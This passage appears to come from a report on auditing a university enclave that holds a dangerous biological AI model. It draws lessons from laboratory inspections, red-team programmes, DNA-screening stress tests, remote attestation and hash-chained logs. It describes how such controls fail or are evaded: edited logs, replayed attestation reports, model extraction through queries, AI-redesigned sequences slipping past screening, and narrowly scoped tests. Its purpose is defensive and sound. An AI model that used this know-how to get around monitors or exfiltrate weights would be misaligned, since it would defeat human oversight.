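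Dugway was a registered laboratory, so federal inspectors visited it throughout this period to check how it stored and handled live anthrax. The regulations did not cover dead spores. Once a batch had passed Dugway's own test for live spores, the programme stopped tracking it, and Dugway could ship it without the approval that a live agent needs. An inspector who asked for the test records would have found that staff had done the test and recorded a pass.

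The test was poor because staff tested only about 5% of each batch and did not always give damaged spores long enough to recover and grow. If 10 live spores remain in a well-mixed batch, the chance that a 5% sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 50 live spores, it is 8%. These figures assume that any live spore in the sample would grow, so the real chance of missing live spores was higher.

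A customer discovered the failure by running its own test on the product. The equivalent in the university's enclave is a file that a reviewer has marked as harmless. Once the file leaves, the controls no longer apply to it, and the approval record looks perfect even if the reviewer was wrong. An assessor who reads only the approvals and opens none of the released files repeats the inspectors' mistake at Dugway.

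The Dugway shipments helped prompt a congressional hearing in July 2015. The next year, GAO's *Improved Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens Needed to Mitigate Risk* found that the programme had responded inconsistently when laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely. It had referred various laboratories for investigation, but not two 2014 incidents at the health department, CDC's parent, and it had no consistent written criteria for deciding. GAO recommended clear definitions of inactivation, and both departments agreed with its recommendations. Since 2017, the regulations have required laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents and to keep a certificate for each treated batch.

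### The escape at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, England, a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. The government-backed Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial shared the site, and both used the outbreak strain, which no longer circulated in animals. The outbreak eventually infected eight premises.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that virus had probably leaked from old drains carrying laboratory waste, and that heavy rain had brought it into the surrounding soil. Lorries from building work on the site then probably carried contaminated mud past the first farm. HSE's camera surveys found cracks, displaced joints and tree roots in the pipes.

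The environment and farming ministry, Defra, had licensed and inspected the laboratories. An inspector touring the rooms could not have seen a broken pipe underground, which partly explains the failure. But Defra and the site's occupants had discussed the condition of the drains for several years, and nobody had replaced them. Defra was also a major funder and customer of the institute, which diagnosed foot-and-mouth disease for the whole country. If its inspectors had shut the site until somebody fixed the drains, the ministry would have lost a service it needed and might have had to pay for the repairs.

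Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the commission that governed HSE, reviewed the rules later that year. He recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement for animal pathogens, as it already did for human ones. The government agreed, and HSE took on the inspections in 2008. HSE's inspectors cannot see underground either, but they can require a camera survey without having to pay for it from their own research budget.

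A funder that inspects an enclave it has paid for has the same conflict of interest that Defra once had. If the inspection goes badly, the funder's programme stops and people ask why it chose the host university.

### GAO's criticisms of the programme

A 2017 GAO report applied a similar standard of independence to the US programme. It noted that CDC and the agriculture department both have laboratories that the programme regulates. The two agencies had taken steps to reduce conflicts of interest, such as having APHIS inspect CDC's laboratories, but mostly in response to particular complaints. They had not formally assessed the risks of the arrangement as a whole.

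GAO also doubted that inspections focused on the most dangerous activities, because the programme had not worked out which activities those were. Experts and laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent a lot of time counting and examining vials, which left less time for other aspects of safety and security.

This complaint has some merit because microbes multiply, so someone could take a drop from a tube of *Brucella* and grow as much as she wants without changing the number of tubes in the freezer. Counting is better at catching careless records. Of the nine losses reported in 2024, the programme attributed eight to poor record-keeping, and the organisation that reported the other later recovered its missing material. Even so, a laboratory that doesn't know how many tubes it owns would struggle to notice if someone stole a whole one.

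Some of these criticisms had already appeared in CDC's own review after Dugway, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, which called for a standardised way to identify the riskiest laboratory activities and for more timely inspection reports. The programme accepted GAO's recommendations in 2017 and published a strategic plan in November 2018. It now publishes its processing times every year. All inspection reports from 2022 to 2024 met the 30-day target, as did 88% in 2025, when a government shutdown caused all but one of the delays.

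The complexity scores are a more substantial improvement, since inspectors use them to visit large laboratories with dangerous agents and poor records most often. However, the scores determine how often inspectors visit, not whether they spend their time counting tubes or watching people work. CDC and APHIS also still run the programme together, so GAO's objection about independence still applies.

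### Do surprise visits reveal more?

There is little direct evidence from laboratories on whether unannounced inspections work better than announced ones. The best studies come from health care. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned about two dozen Danish public hospitals to accreditation visits with or without advance warning. They found no significant difference in how well the two groups met the standards. With so few hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that hospitals do much worse when surveyors arrive unexpectedly.

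Research on US hospitals suggests that staff behave differently when inspectors are present. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), Barnett, Olenski and Jena compared older patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of the patients admitted during inspections had died, against 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death for every 830 patients. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals.

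Nobody assigned patients to inspection weeks at random, but the hospitals did not know when inspectors would come, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The reason for the gap is unclear, as Barnett and colleagues found no matching change in the safety measures they examined, such as hospital infections. Perhaps staff were more attentive during inspection weeks.

US nursing homes provide a third kind of evidence. Their regular inspections are unannounced but must take place within 15 months of the last one, so managers can guess roughly when to expect the next. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, used payroll records to show that staffing tended to rise before and during inspections and fall afterwards. The rise beforehand suggests that homes anticipated the visits.

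These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The Danish trial measured what inspectors recorded, much of which concerned policies and routines that a hospital could not easily change in a few weeks. The American studies measured deaths and staffing, which can change from week to week. The American hospitals also apparently improved during unannounced visits, which keep staff from preparing in advance but not from knowing that an inspector is present.

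An enclave's assessor should therefore limit unannounced checks to things that staff could change in a day, such as propped doors, shared passwords and extra cables. She gains little by asking for the network diagram without notice, and the one engineer who understands it may be on holiday. To learn how reviewers behave when nobody is watching, she should look at evidence from before she arrived. The payroll records revealed what nursing home inspectors could not see, and an output queue's timestamps could do the same. If they show that a reviewer approved 400 files in ten minutes last March, she should not be reassured by his careful work during the visit.

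### What a visitor to an enclave could see

The table applies these lessons to the university's four claims.

| Claim | What a visitor could notice | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The weights cannot leave | An unlabelled cable, open USB ports, a backup drive in an office | A connection hidden inside permitted traffic, or a copy made last year |
| Only approved people reach the model | A shared password, or a departed scientist's badge that still works | An approved user who lets a friend work through his screen at home |
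| Every output is checked before release | A reviewer who approves files unopened, or has far too many to read | An export route that bypasses the queue |
| The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed | An administrator who can edit the log from her desk | An entry that someone deleted before the visit |

Most items in the middle column are gaps between procedure and practice, and a visit is the best way to find them. The assessor might watch a reviewer process the next file, then ask what he does when he is alone and 50 files are waiting. She should ask his colleague the same question separately. If the written procedure requires two reviewers but the rota lists only one on Fridays, the claim that two people review files is false on those days.

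The inspector can also start at the server that holds the weights and follow every cable until it reaches something on the diagram. An extra cable might lead to a maintenance modem that the supplier installed and everyone forgot. She can count the drives and ask what happened to the old ones. Government agencies can sell or donate laboratory equipment they no longer need, and in October 2026 GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* called for action on the security risks of doing so. A university that sells a used server with its disks inside could give the weights to the buyer.

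This works only if the funder's assessor can visit the room where the hardware is kept. If the university rents its enclave from a cloud company, the weights may be in a data centre among thousands of identical machines, and the company is unlikely to let her trace its cables. She could still inspect staff, accounts and review procedures, but she would need other evidence about the hardware.

A network path is much harder to see than a cable. The same wire can carry both permitted software updates and stolen files, and a single line in a firewall's settings can open a route without changing anything in the room. A tour of a server room therefore cannot show whether the firewall works, just as the inspectors' tour at Dugway did not show whether the radiation had worked.

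A copy made last year is even harder to detect. A stolen vial leaves a gap in the freezer, but copying an adapter leaves the original in place with the same size and contents, so the assessor could count the files every month and never notice. She can discover the theft only from a trace of the copying, such as a log entry from the time or a drive that someone signed out and never returned. If the thief was an administrator who could edit the log, the entry may be gone.

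## Penetration tests and red-team audits

An assessor cannot tell from touring the enclave whether somebody copied the adapter last year, but she can hire skilled people to try to copy it and find out whether the university notices. Sellers use the terms "penetration test" and "red-team audit" loosely, so a funder who reads that an enclave "passed a penetration test" should ask what the testers did.

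### Scans, penetration tests and red-team audits

The cheapest option is a vulnerability scan. A program checks each machine against a database of known faults, such as missing security updates, and lists any it finds. The university could run one every week. Some entries will be false alarms, and a scan does not show whether a thief could combine several minor faults to reach the weights.

In a penetration test, people are authorised to try to break a defined set of controls within agreed limits. The university might give two testers a researcher's account and ten days to get a file past the output queue. A red-team audit is broader. The team gets a goal, such as removing the dummy adapter, and pursues it as a real adversary would, while most of the defenders don't know a test is under way.

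| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | List known faults | Break particular controls | Reach a target |
| Scope | Every machine on a list | Systems named in the contract | Anything that leads to the target, including people and buildings, unless the contract forbids it |
| What defenders know | Usually everything | Usually that a test is on | Nothing, apart from a few managers |
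| Result | Possible faults, some of them false alarms | Faults the testers managed to exploit | Whether the team reached the target, and whether and when anyone noticed |

A red-team audit is a poor way to compile a list of faults, because the team needs only one route to its target and may ignore the others. Penetration testers don't have to hide, so they usually find more faults per day. A new enclave should probably have a penetration test first, because the university learns little from a red team that gets in through a fault any scan would have found.

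AI developers also use "red teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A developer can do that thoroughly without learning anything about whether someone could steal the weights.

### From contract to retest

Testers need permission from everyone who owns part of the target, because an unauthorised break-in is a crime. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them and given them a letter saying so, but the county owned the building. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. Similarly, a university that rents its enclave from a cloud company cannot authorise an attack on the company's machines.

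The contract should name the target, the dates, the accounts the testers start with and the systems they must leave alone. It also needs a phone number either side can call to stop the test, and instructions for testers who find the real weights or signs of a real intruder. Written limits are not enough, because several tests in 2026 went beyond theirs.

During the test, the team keeps a timed record of everything it does, which the managers who know about the test can compare with the enclave's logs and alerts. If the team opened a restricted folder at 10:14 on Tuesday and no alert followed, the university has found a possible gap in its monitoring, even if the team never got the adapter out.

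The final report should describe each fault, what the team achieved with it, how the defenders responded, and which parts of the enclave the team did not test. Thieves could also use these details, so the university and the assessor should store the full version securely. The funder may need only a summary of the target, scope, duration, results and unrepaired faults.

The university then repairs the faults, and the testers try again. They should vary their attempts, in case the repair stops only the exact action in the report.

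### Threat-led testing in European finance

Financial regulators have the most developed system of red-team audits. The Bank of England launched its CBEST scheme in 2014, and in 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common European framework that each country could choose whether to adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years, though an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often.

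Each test starts with an outside intelligence provider, which researches who is likely to attack the bank and what they would want. The red team builds its scenarios from that research. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets the live systems the bank uses for its customers. Inside the bank, only a small control team knows about it. An official from the supervising authority follows the test from start to finish.

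If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account on the next system. This is a sensible use of an expensive team's time, because a real attacker might spend a year getting past the outer defences, and the bank wants to know what would happen afterwards. After the attack, the red team and the defenders go through it together and compare what each side did and saw.

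Under DORA, some firms may use their own staff as the red team if the authority approves, but they must hire outsiders for at least every third test, and the intelligence provider must always come from outside. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must use outside testers every time. These banks still hire and pay the testers, so the official observer is an important safeguard.

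At the end, the authority issues a document confirming that the test followed the rules. A bank can receive the same document whether its staff caught the red team on the first day or noticed nothing for 12 weeks. The document is meant to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it, but a customer could easily mistake it for a pass.

Banks and authorities keep the results of individual tests confidential because a thief could use them. The Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of CBEST tests, which describe recurring weaknesses in areas such as software updates, access rights and monitoring. Banks can learn from these summaries, but customers cannot use them to find out how their own bank performed.

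A funder of biological enclaves could copy the independent observer, the research on likely attackers and the leg-up. The three-year interval is too long for an enclave that changes every week, so the university would also need its nightly tests and a new red-team audit after any major redesign. A university enclave is much smaller than a bank, so its testers might not need 12 weeks.

### What CISA's red teams found

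The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more open about individual tests and has published several detailed accounts with names removed. Its red teams attack federal agencies, as well as companies that ask for a test.

In 2022, a CISA team attacked a large organisation that ran critical infrastructure at several sites. The team moved between sites and got close to the organisation's most sensitive systems, but an extra login check kept it out of one of them. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, yet its staff never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

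In 2023, a CISA red team attacked a federal agency without warning its defenders. The team took complete control of one part of the network, and the defenders didn't notice for about five months. CISA then told them about the attack and helped them improve their monitoring. A ten-day test might have shown that the team could get in, but not how long it could stay undetected.

In a case CISA published in November 2024, its team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a tool another company had left behind after an earlier security test. The defenders saw signs of the intrusion but were slow to act on them. The organisation's leaders had also played down a weakness that their own security staff had pointed out.

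These accounts show that an organisation can have good documents, trained staff and monitoring software and still not notice a patient intruder. CISA presumably publishes the cases with the most useful lessons, so they can't be used to estimate how often defenders fail. Even an enclave operator's sincere belief that nobody has ever broken in is weak evidence unless someone has tested whether the operator would notice.

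### A perimeter survey of five BSL-4 laboratories

Security assessments of laboratories have often been less aggressive than penetration tests. In 2008, GAO examined perimeter security at the five BSL-4 laboratories then operating in the United States. Investigators visited each site and checked for 15 controls, including fences, cameras, armed guards and vehicle checks. GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008) reports that one laboratory had all 15 controls, while the others had 14, 13, 4 and 3.

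GAO did not attack the laboratories or test whether the controls worked, but at the laboratory with three controls, its investigators saw a pedestrian enter the building through an unguarded loading dock. Another laboratory had a window directly into the room where staff handled the pathogens.

CDC had approved the security plans of both weak laboratories. Its rules required each laboratory to assess its own risks and write an adequate plan, but did not specify any outer controls. The three strong laboratories, one of which was a military site, had to meet extra requirements from other federal agencies.

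When GAO returned in 2009, both weak laboratories had added controls. GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2009) reports that one had gone from three to six, with two more due that autumn, and the other from four to six. CDC had taken little action by then. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented after CDC and the agriculture department proposed minimum security standards in October 2011, although CDC did not expect the rules to take effect for another year.

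The second laboratory's head of research operations disputed the findings, saying that the windows were more than seven feet above the ground, made of bulletproof glass, barred on the inside and connected to an alarm. GAO replied that the window had allowed "visual" access from a nearby roof and was not blast-proof. But the item on GAO's list was whether a window gave direct access to the laboratory, which most readers would take to mean a way in. A team with permission to try the window could have found out whether it was one, and GAO could have listed sight lines and blast resistance separately.

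The survey also left out computer security, the inside of the laboratories and the risk from staff. The last omission was serious. In August 2008, a month before GAO finished its report, the FBI named an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax as the person behind the 2001 letters, though he had died before any trial. If the FBI was right, all 15 outer controls could have worked without stopping him.

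### The covert DNA order

Researchers at MIT ran a much more realistic test of a different biosecurity control. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often screen orders for dangerous sequences and check whether the customer seems legitimate. In 2023, the researchers sent 38 suppliers lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 reportedly shipped the fragments. The team also obtained genetic material for the toxin ricin, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

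The test exposed a gap in the whole system, so its result of 36 out of 38 is not quite a 95% failure rate for the suppliers. Each supplier could see only its own order. Esvelt (2024), whose laboratory ran the test, told a Senate committee that companies could legally sell such fragments and had nobody to tell them which customers and projects were legitimate. Some suppliers may therefore have followed every rule that applied to them. An auditor who checked each company separately could have missed the gap.

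The result describes screening as it was in October 2023. Later tests have looked at different weaknesses. In one, done entirely on computers, Microsoft researchers and their partners tested whether screening software could recognise dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The original software missed many of the redesigned sequences, and the researchers told its developers before publishing. After the software was patched, it caught on average about 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work.

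That study, published in *Science* in 2025, covered the full cycle of attack, repair and retest. The remaining 3% still matters if an adversary can make many attempts, and the software will need further tests as design tools improve. Chan and colleagues still regard AI-redesigned sequences as a concern for systems that look for similarity to known hazards. The Microsoft team also judged some of its test materials too dangerous to publish openly, and Carter and Butchello describe how it arranged tiered access to them. An enclave's red-team report may need similar limits on access.

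A software test doesn't show how a supplier's staff respond to a suspicious customer. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) to test the whole process in 2024 and 2025, using different types of customer and sequences of different risk to examine screening and follow-up. EBRC (2025) recommended to the US government that trusted third parties run end-to-end tests. ARI, an American advocacy group, goes further in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), calling for suppliers to federally funded researchers to undergo audits, stress tests and red-teaming instead of just declaring that they comply.

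### What a clean report means

If a red team spends three weeks trying to get the adapter out of the university's enclave and fails, the enclave may be secure, or the team may have missed a flaw. The 3/*n* rule for repeated trials does not help, because the team carried out one long search rather than hundreds of separate trials.

If a team has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that three independent teams all miss it is

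> 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Real teams are rarely independent. They attend the same courses, use the same tools and start with whatever worked for their last client. Suppose that half of all flaws are familiar, and each team has a 90% chance of finding one of those. The other half are unfamiliar, and each team has only a 10% chance. A single team still finds half of all flaws on average, but the chance that three teams all miss one is now

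> (0.5 × 0.1³) + (0.5 × 0.9³) = 36.5%

| Teams | Chance that all miss the flaw, if independent | Chance that all miss it, if they think alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

In this example, nearly all the flaws that three teams miss are unfamiliar ones, so a fourth team of the same kind would add little. The university would do better to hire someone with a different background. For instance, a biologist who has trained genome models might notice a way for results to leave the enclave that a network specialist would overlook.

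An enclave is also likely to have more than one flaw. If it has ten, and three independent teams each have a 50% chance of finding any one of them, there is about a 74% chance that at least one flaw will remain after the university repairs everything the teams report.

Comparing the teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This method works only if the teams search independently, because teams that think alike will produce similar lists and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

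A clean report should still lower a funder's estimate of the chance that an enclave has a serious flaw. If her estimate was 60%, a clean report from one team that would find such a flaw half the time should lower it to 43%. Clean reports from three such teams should lower it to 16% if the teams are independent, but only to 35% if they think alike. These figures are imprecise because nobody knows a team's true chance of finding a flaw. She could roughly estimate that chance by having someone plant a few harmless flaws in a copy of the enclave and counting how many the team finds.

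A penetration test's chance of finding a flaw depends partly on the testers' time and skill. A team with three weeks and a fixed budget may have a reasonable chance of finding flaws that a criminal would use, but a poor chance of finding those that a foreign intelligence service could spend two years looking for. The test report should state how many people worked on the test, for how long, and what kind of adversary they were imitating.

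### How scope can make a test worthless

An operator can get a clean report from an excellent team by excluding the routes a thief would use from the test's scope. This is not necessarily dishonest, because most exclusions have a legitimate reason.

| Left out | The operator's reason | What a clean report cannot then rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Managers do not want testers to deceive their colleagues | A reviewer or administrator who helps a thief, knowingly or not |
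| Suppliers | The cloud company's contract forbids the test | A route through the company's machines or maintenance staff |
| Output queue | A test could delay researchers' papers | A forbidden file that leaves as an ordinary result |

The last exclusion would make a test of the university's enclave almost pointless. The output queue is the only route that the enclave deliberately keeps open, so a thief would probably try it first. A red team barred from using it would mostly be testing routes that the university had already closed.

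Many European banks rent their computers from the same few companies, so financial regulators have had to include suppliers in their testing rules. Under DORA, a bank whose test covers an outside technology provider must ensure that the provider takes part. If a test for one bank could harm the provider's other customers, several banks can take part in a pooled test. Universities that use the same cloud company could also pool their tests.

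Testers should not threaten staff or approach their families, and the university can reasonably refuse to let them deceive a junior technician who might be blamed for it. If it refuses, testers can start with an ordinary employee's account, as if the deception had worked, which is known as a leg-up. The funder would learn how far a thief could get from there, but not how easily the staff would be fooled.

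The assessor should set or at least approve the scope of the test, checking it against the university's precise containment claim. If the claim mentions backups but the contract leaves out the backup server, the test has not covered the claim. The summary for the funder should list every exclusion near the top, beside the result.

### How much access testers should get

Testers who know a system well can find more faults in the time they have, but they can also do more damage if they are careless or dishonest. Developers of general-purpose AI have argued about this trade-off with the outside organisations that evaluate their models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the dispute in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and expert consultations,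 involving 39 people in all. Google supported the project, so the developers' side may have influenced it.

Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. Testers with black-box access can only send queries to the model and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings or fine-tune it. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's documents.

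Black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs and may misunderstand why the model responds as it does, which is the case for giving them deeper access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but does not define the term. Developers worry that an evaluator will leak or steal the model, or that someone will steal the evaluator's password. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

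The RUSI paper rates how much each type of access adds to various risks. The table gives some of those ratings, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

| Access | Theft of the model | Stolen passwords or keys | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High |
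| Computing infrastructure | Medium | High | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, since a tester could use the model's answers to train an imitation of it. Hurel and colleagues also consider infrastructure access the hardest kind to detect and revoke. CISA's team, for example, broke in through the tool another tester had left behind. After a test, someone other than the testers should check that their accounts no longer work and that they have left nothing running.

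Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting testers, recording their sessions, giving them credentials that expire automatically, and making them work in environments from which they cannot export anything. These precautions are good for people evaluating a model but less convincing for people testing an enclave. Enclave testers are hired to break the environment that is supposed to stop them from taking the weights, so a successful test also defeats that precaution.

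The RUSI paper covers closed general-purpose models and leaves out specialised ones. The dispute is easier to settle for the university's enclave, because its assessor is testing whether files can leave the enclave, and only an evaluator testing what a model can do needs the model itself. The red team needs network diagrams, accounts and perhaps administrators' help, but it can work without the biological model.

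### Testing with a harmless stand-in

The university can therefore replace the dangerous model with a harmless one for most of the test. The yeast adapter from the performance tests would work if it had the same permissions, backups and monitoring as the real model. The university would lose nothing of value if the red team stole the adapter, so it can hire the best testers available, give them detailed plans of the enclave, and let them complete the theft. With the real weights, a cautious operator would stop the team at the last step and might never learn whether the final alarm worked.

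The security staff must believe that the stand-in is real. If they know that the team is only after a yeast model, they may respond more slowly to an alert or treat it as an exercise. A few managers should know the truth, as in the European tests, and everyone else should see an ordinary file with an ordinary name.

A stand-in such as a yeast model will not produce the dangerous sequences that the output check is supposed to catch, so the assessor needs the marked files from the performance tests to evaluate that check. The red team can use the stand-in to test whether the enclave stops a user from sending enough queries to train an imitation, but not to learn how useful an imitation of the real model would be. A few approved scientists could study that inside the enclave, without giving the red team access to the real weights.

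Deciding where to put the stand-in is harder. If it sits beside the real model in the working enclave, a team that reaches the stand-in may be able to reach the real model too. As with the shutdown tests, the university could run the first test before it loads the real weights and run later tests on a copy of the enclave. But the copy may differ from the original in some small setting that a thief could use, which is partly why European regulators insist on testing live systems. The university has a better reason than a bank to accept a copy, because a bank can usually reverse a fraudulent payment but the university cannot take back a stolen model.

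## Remote attestation and tamper-evident records

A red team's report covers the software that the enclave was running during the test. The university could later install a different version without a funder knowing. With remote attestation, the computer's hardware signs a report of which software it has loaded, and the funder can verify the signature from anywhere without relying on the university's word.

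### How the proof works

Attestation uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

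The second tool is a digital signature, which shows who produced a message. The signer keeps a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. A chip designed for attestation holds a private key that ordinary software cannot read, and the chip's manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

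The proof then takes five steps:

1. The server starts from code in read-only memory. This code hashes the next program, the bootloader, and stores the hash where the bootloader cannot alter it.
2. The bootloader hashes the operating system before starting it. The operating system can do the same for the programs that run the model, check outputs and write the log.
3. An outside checker sends the server a random number.
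4. The chip signs the stored hashes, known as measurements, together with the random number.
5. The checker verifies the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

If someone has changed a line of the output checker, its measurement will no longer match the list.

The random number prevents the university from reusing an old report. Without it, a dishonest administrator could save a genuine report on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's report every day afterwards. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains that a matching number proves the chip signed the report after the checker chose the number. It also warns that the measurements may be much older than the signature. If a server starts up in March and a hacker takes over a running program in April, the server may still produce a valid report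 in May, because the report describes what it loaded in March.

RFC 9334 comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and defines the roles in this process.

| Role | What it does | In the example enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed measurements | The university's servers |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip makers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The assessor |
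| Verifier | Checks the signatures and compares the measurements | A service run by the assessor |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The funder |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the university both supplied the approved measurements and ran the verifier, it could approve whatever its servers were running, and the funder would have little more than the university's own declaration to rely on.

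### A daily check on the example enclave

A measurement identifies a piece of software but does not show whether it does what it should. The university therefore publishes the enclave's source code, and the assessor reads it. She might confirm that the output queue is the only way to send a file out, and that the model answers a query only after the logging program has recorded it.

The servers run a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler makes from the source code the assessor has read. Compilers often include details such as the date or the name of a folder, so two honest people can compile the same code and get files with different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the assessor can compile the code herself and compare her hash with the university's. If they match, and her compiler and other tools are sound, she knows that the university's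 file came from the code she reviewed. She then adds the hash to the approved list.

Every morning, the verifier sends each server a new random number, checks the replies and tells the funder whether they all match. If the university updates its software weekly, the assessor has about 52 versions to approve each year, so she will have to concentrate on what has changed. She also needs to remove old versions from the list, because otherwise an administrator could reinstall one with a known flaw and still pass.

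A daily check may come too late, because altered software could ignore the enclave's cap on outgoing data and send out the 200-megabyte adapter within minutes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which the model is stored encrypted and a separate service releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation, so a server that started with unapproved software would never receive it. The funder, or the laboratory that supplied the viral data, could run this service. However, research stops if the key service breaks down.

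Attestation is most useful for the university's third and fourth claims, on output checking and logs. Researchers using the Greater Manchester Care Record could export unchecked files because its software did not enforce the rule against doing so. An assessor can rule out such a gap by reading the code, and attestation shows each day that the servers loaded the code she read. It also supports the first claim, to the extent that the approved software gives the weights no other way out. It helps less with the second claim because, although the software can check a password or hardware key, attestation cannot show who is using it.

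### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation cannot detect a flaw in approved software. The All of Us workbench let researchers download restricted data after ticking a box. If its operator had used attestation, the servers would have passed, because they were running exactly the software the operator had installed. The assessor has to find such flaws by reading the code and testing it.

The verifier also learns nothing about machines it does not contact. The university could have four servers that pass every check and a fifth, in another building, that holds an unencrypted backup of the weights. Finding the fifth server would take a site inspection or a red team.

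People with legitimate access can also do harm while every server runs approved software. Reviewers can be careless, administrators can conspire, and users can train an imitation of the model on its answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Attestable Audits* that their attested system does not prevent users from extracting a model this way.

Finally, somebody may have copied the weights before the first check. If the university fine-tuned the model on its ordinary computing cluster and moved it into the enclave later, a copy could still be on the cluster's disks. Fine-tuning the model inside the attested servers would be better. The laboratory that supplied the viral data could insist on this by encrypting the data and releasing the key only to those servers.

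### Hash-chained logs

Hashes can also show whether someone has changed a log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

> hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, using a function such as SHA-256. Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and an administrator changes entry 4,000 to hide a large export. That entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of entry 4,001, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

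However, an administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 4,000 onwards in a fraction of a second, and the altered chain will look perfect. To prevent this, someone outside the university has to keep a recent hash. If the funder receives the latest one every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without contradicting the funder's records. Each hash is only 32 bytes long and does not reveal what the scientists asked.

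A hash chain cannot show that the log is complete. If the logging program never records an export, the next event takes the next place in the chain, and every hash is correct. The chain also preserves false entries along with true ones. The assessor therefore needs to perform known actions and look for them in the log.

Attestation helps prevent gaps in the log if the approved software must write an entry before it answers a query or releases a file. An event can then go unrecorded only if the software has a flaw or the event happens outside the software. For example, a technician who removes a backup drive may leave no entry.

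### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a large working system on these ideas. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple wants to show that not even its own staff can read them. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company lists the measurements of all the system's software in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with measurements in this log can read it. This is better protection than a daily check, because a server running unlisted software could not decrypt any requests.

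Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, download a version of the software and run it on a Mac. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of listing it in the log, so a flawed version could be in use for almost three months before outside researchers see it. An enclave for a dangerous model should run only versions that have already been reviewed. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to study much of the system as machine code and cannot rebuild all of it themselves.

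The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), praised parts of Apple's design but objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers, so a user who suspected Apple of cheating would have had to rely on a report signed by Apple.

Apple partly addressed this objection in June 2026, when it extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of any component that could leak user data now relies on hardware from at least two independent companies. To forge a report, someone would have to defeat the hardware from each company. Apple still approves all the software. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

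Even this system depends on a conventional audit. Apple publishes a quarterly SOC 3 report, in which an outside auditor examines how staff set up and protect the servers but gives no opinion on the AI services themselves. A chip can sign a report about its software, but people still have to make sure that nobody tampered with the server on its way to the data centre.

### Testing a model that nobody will share

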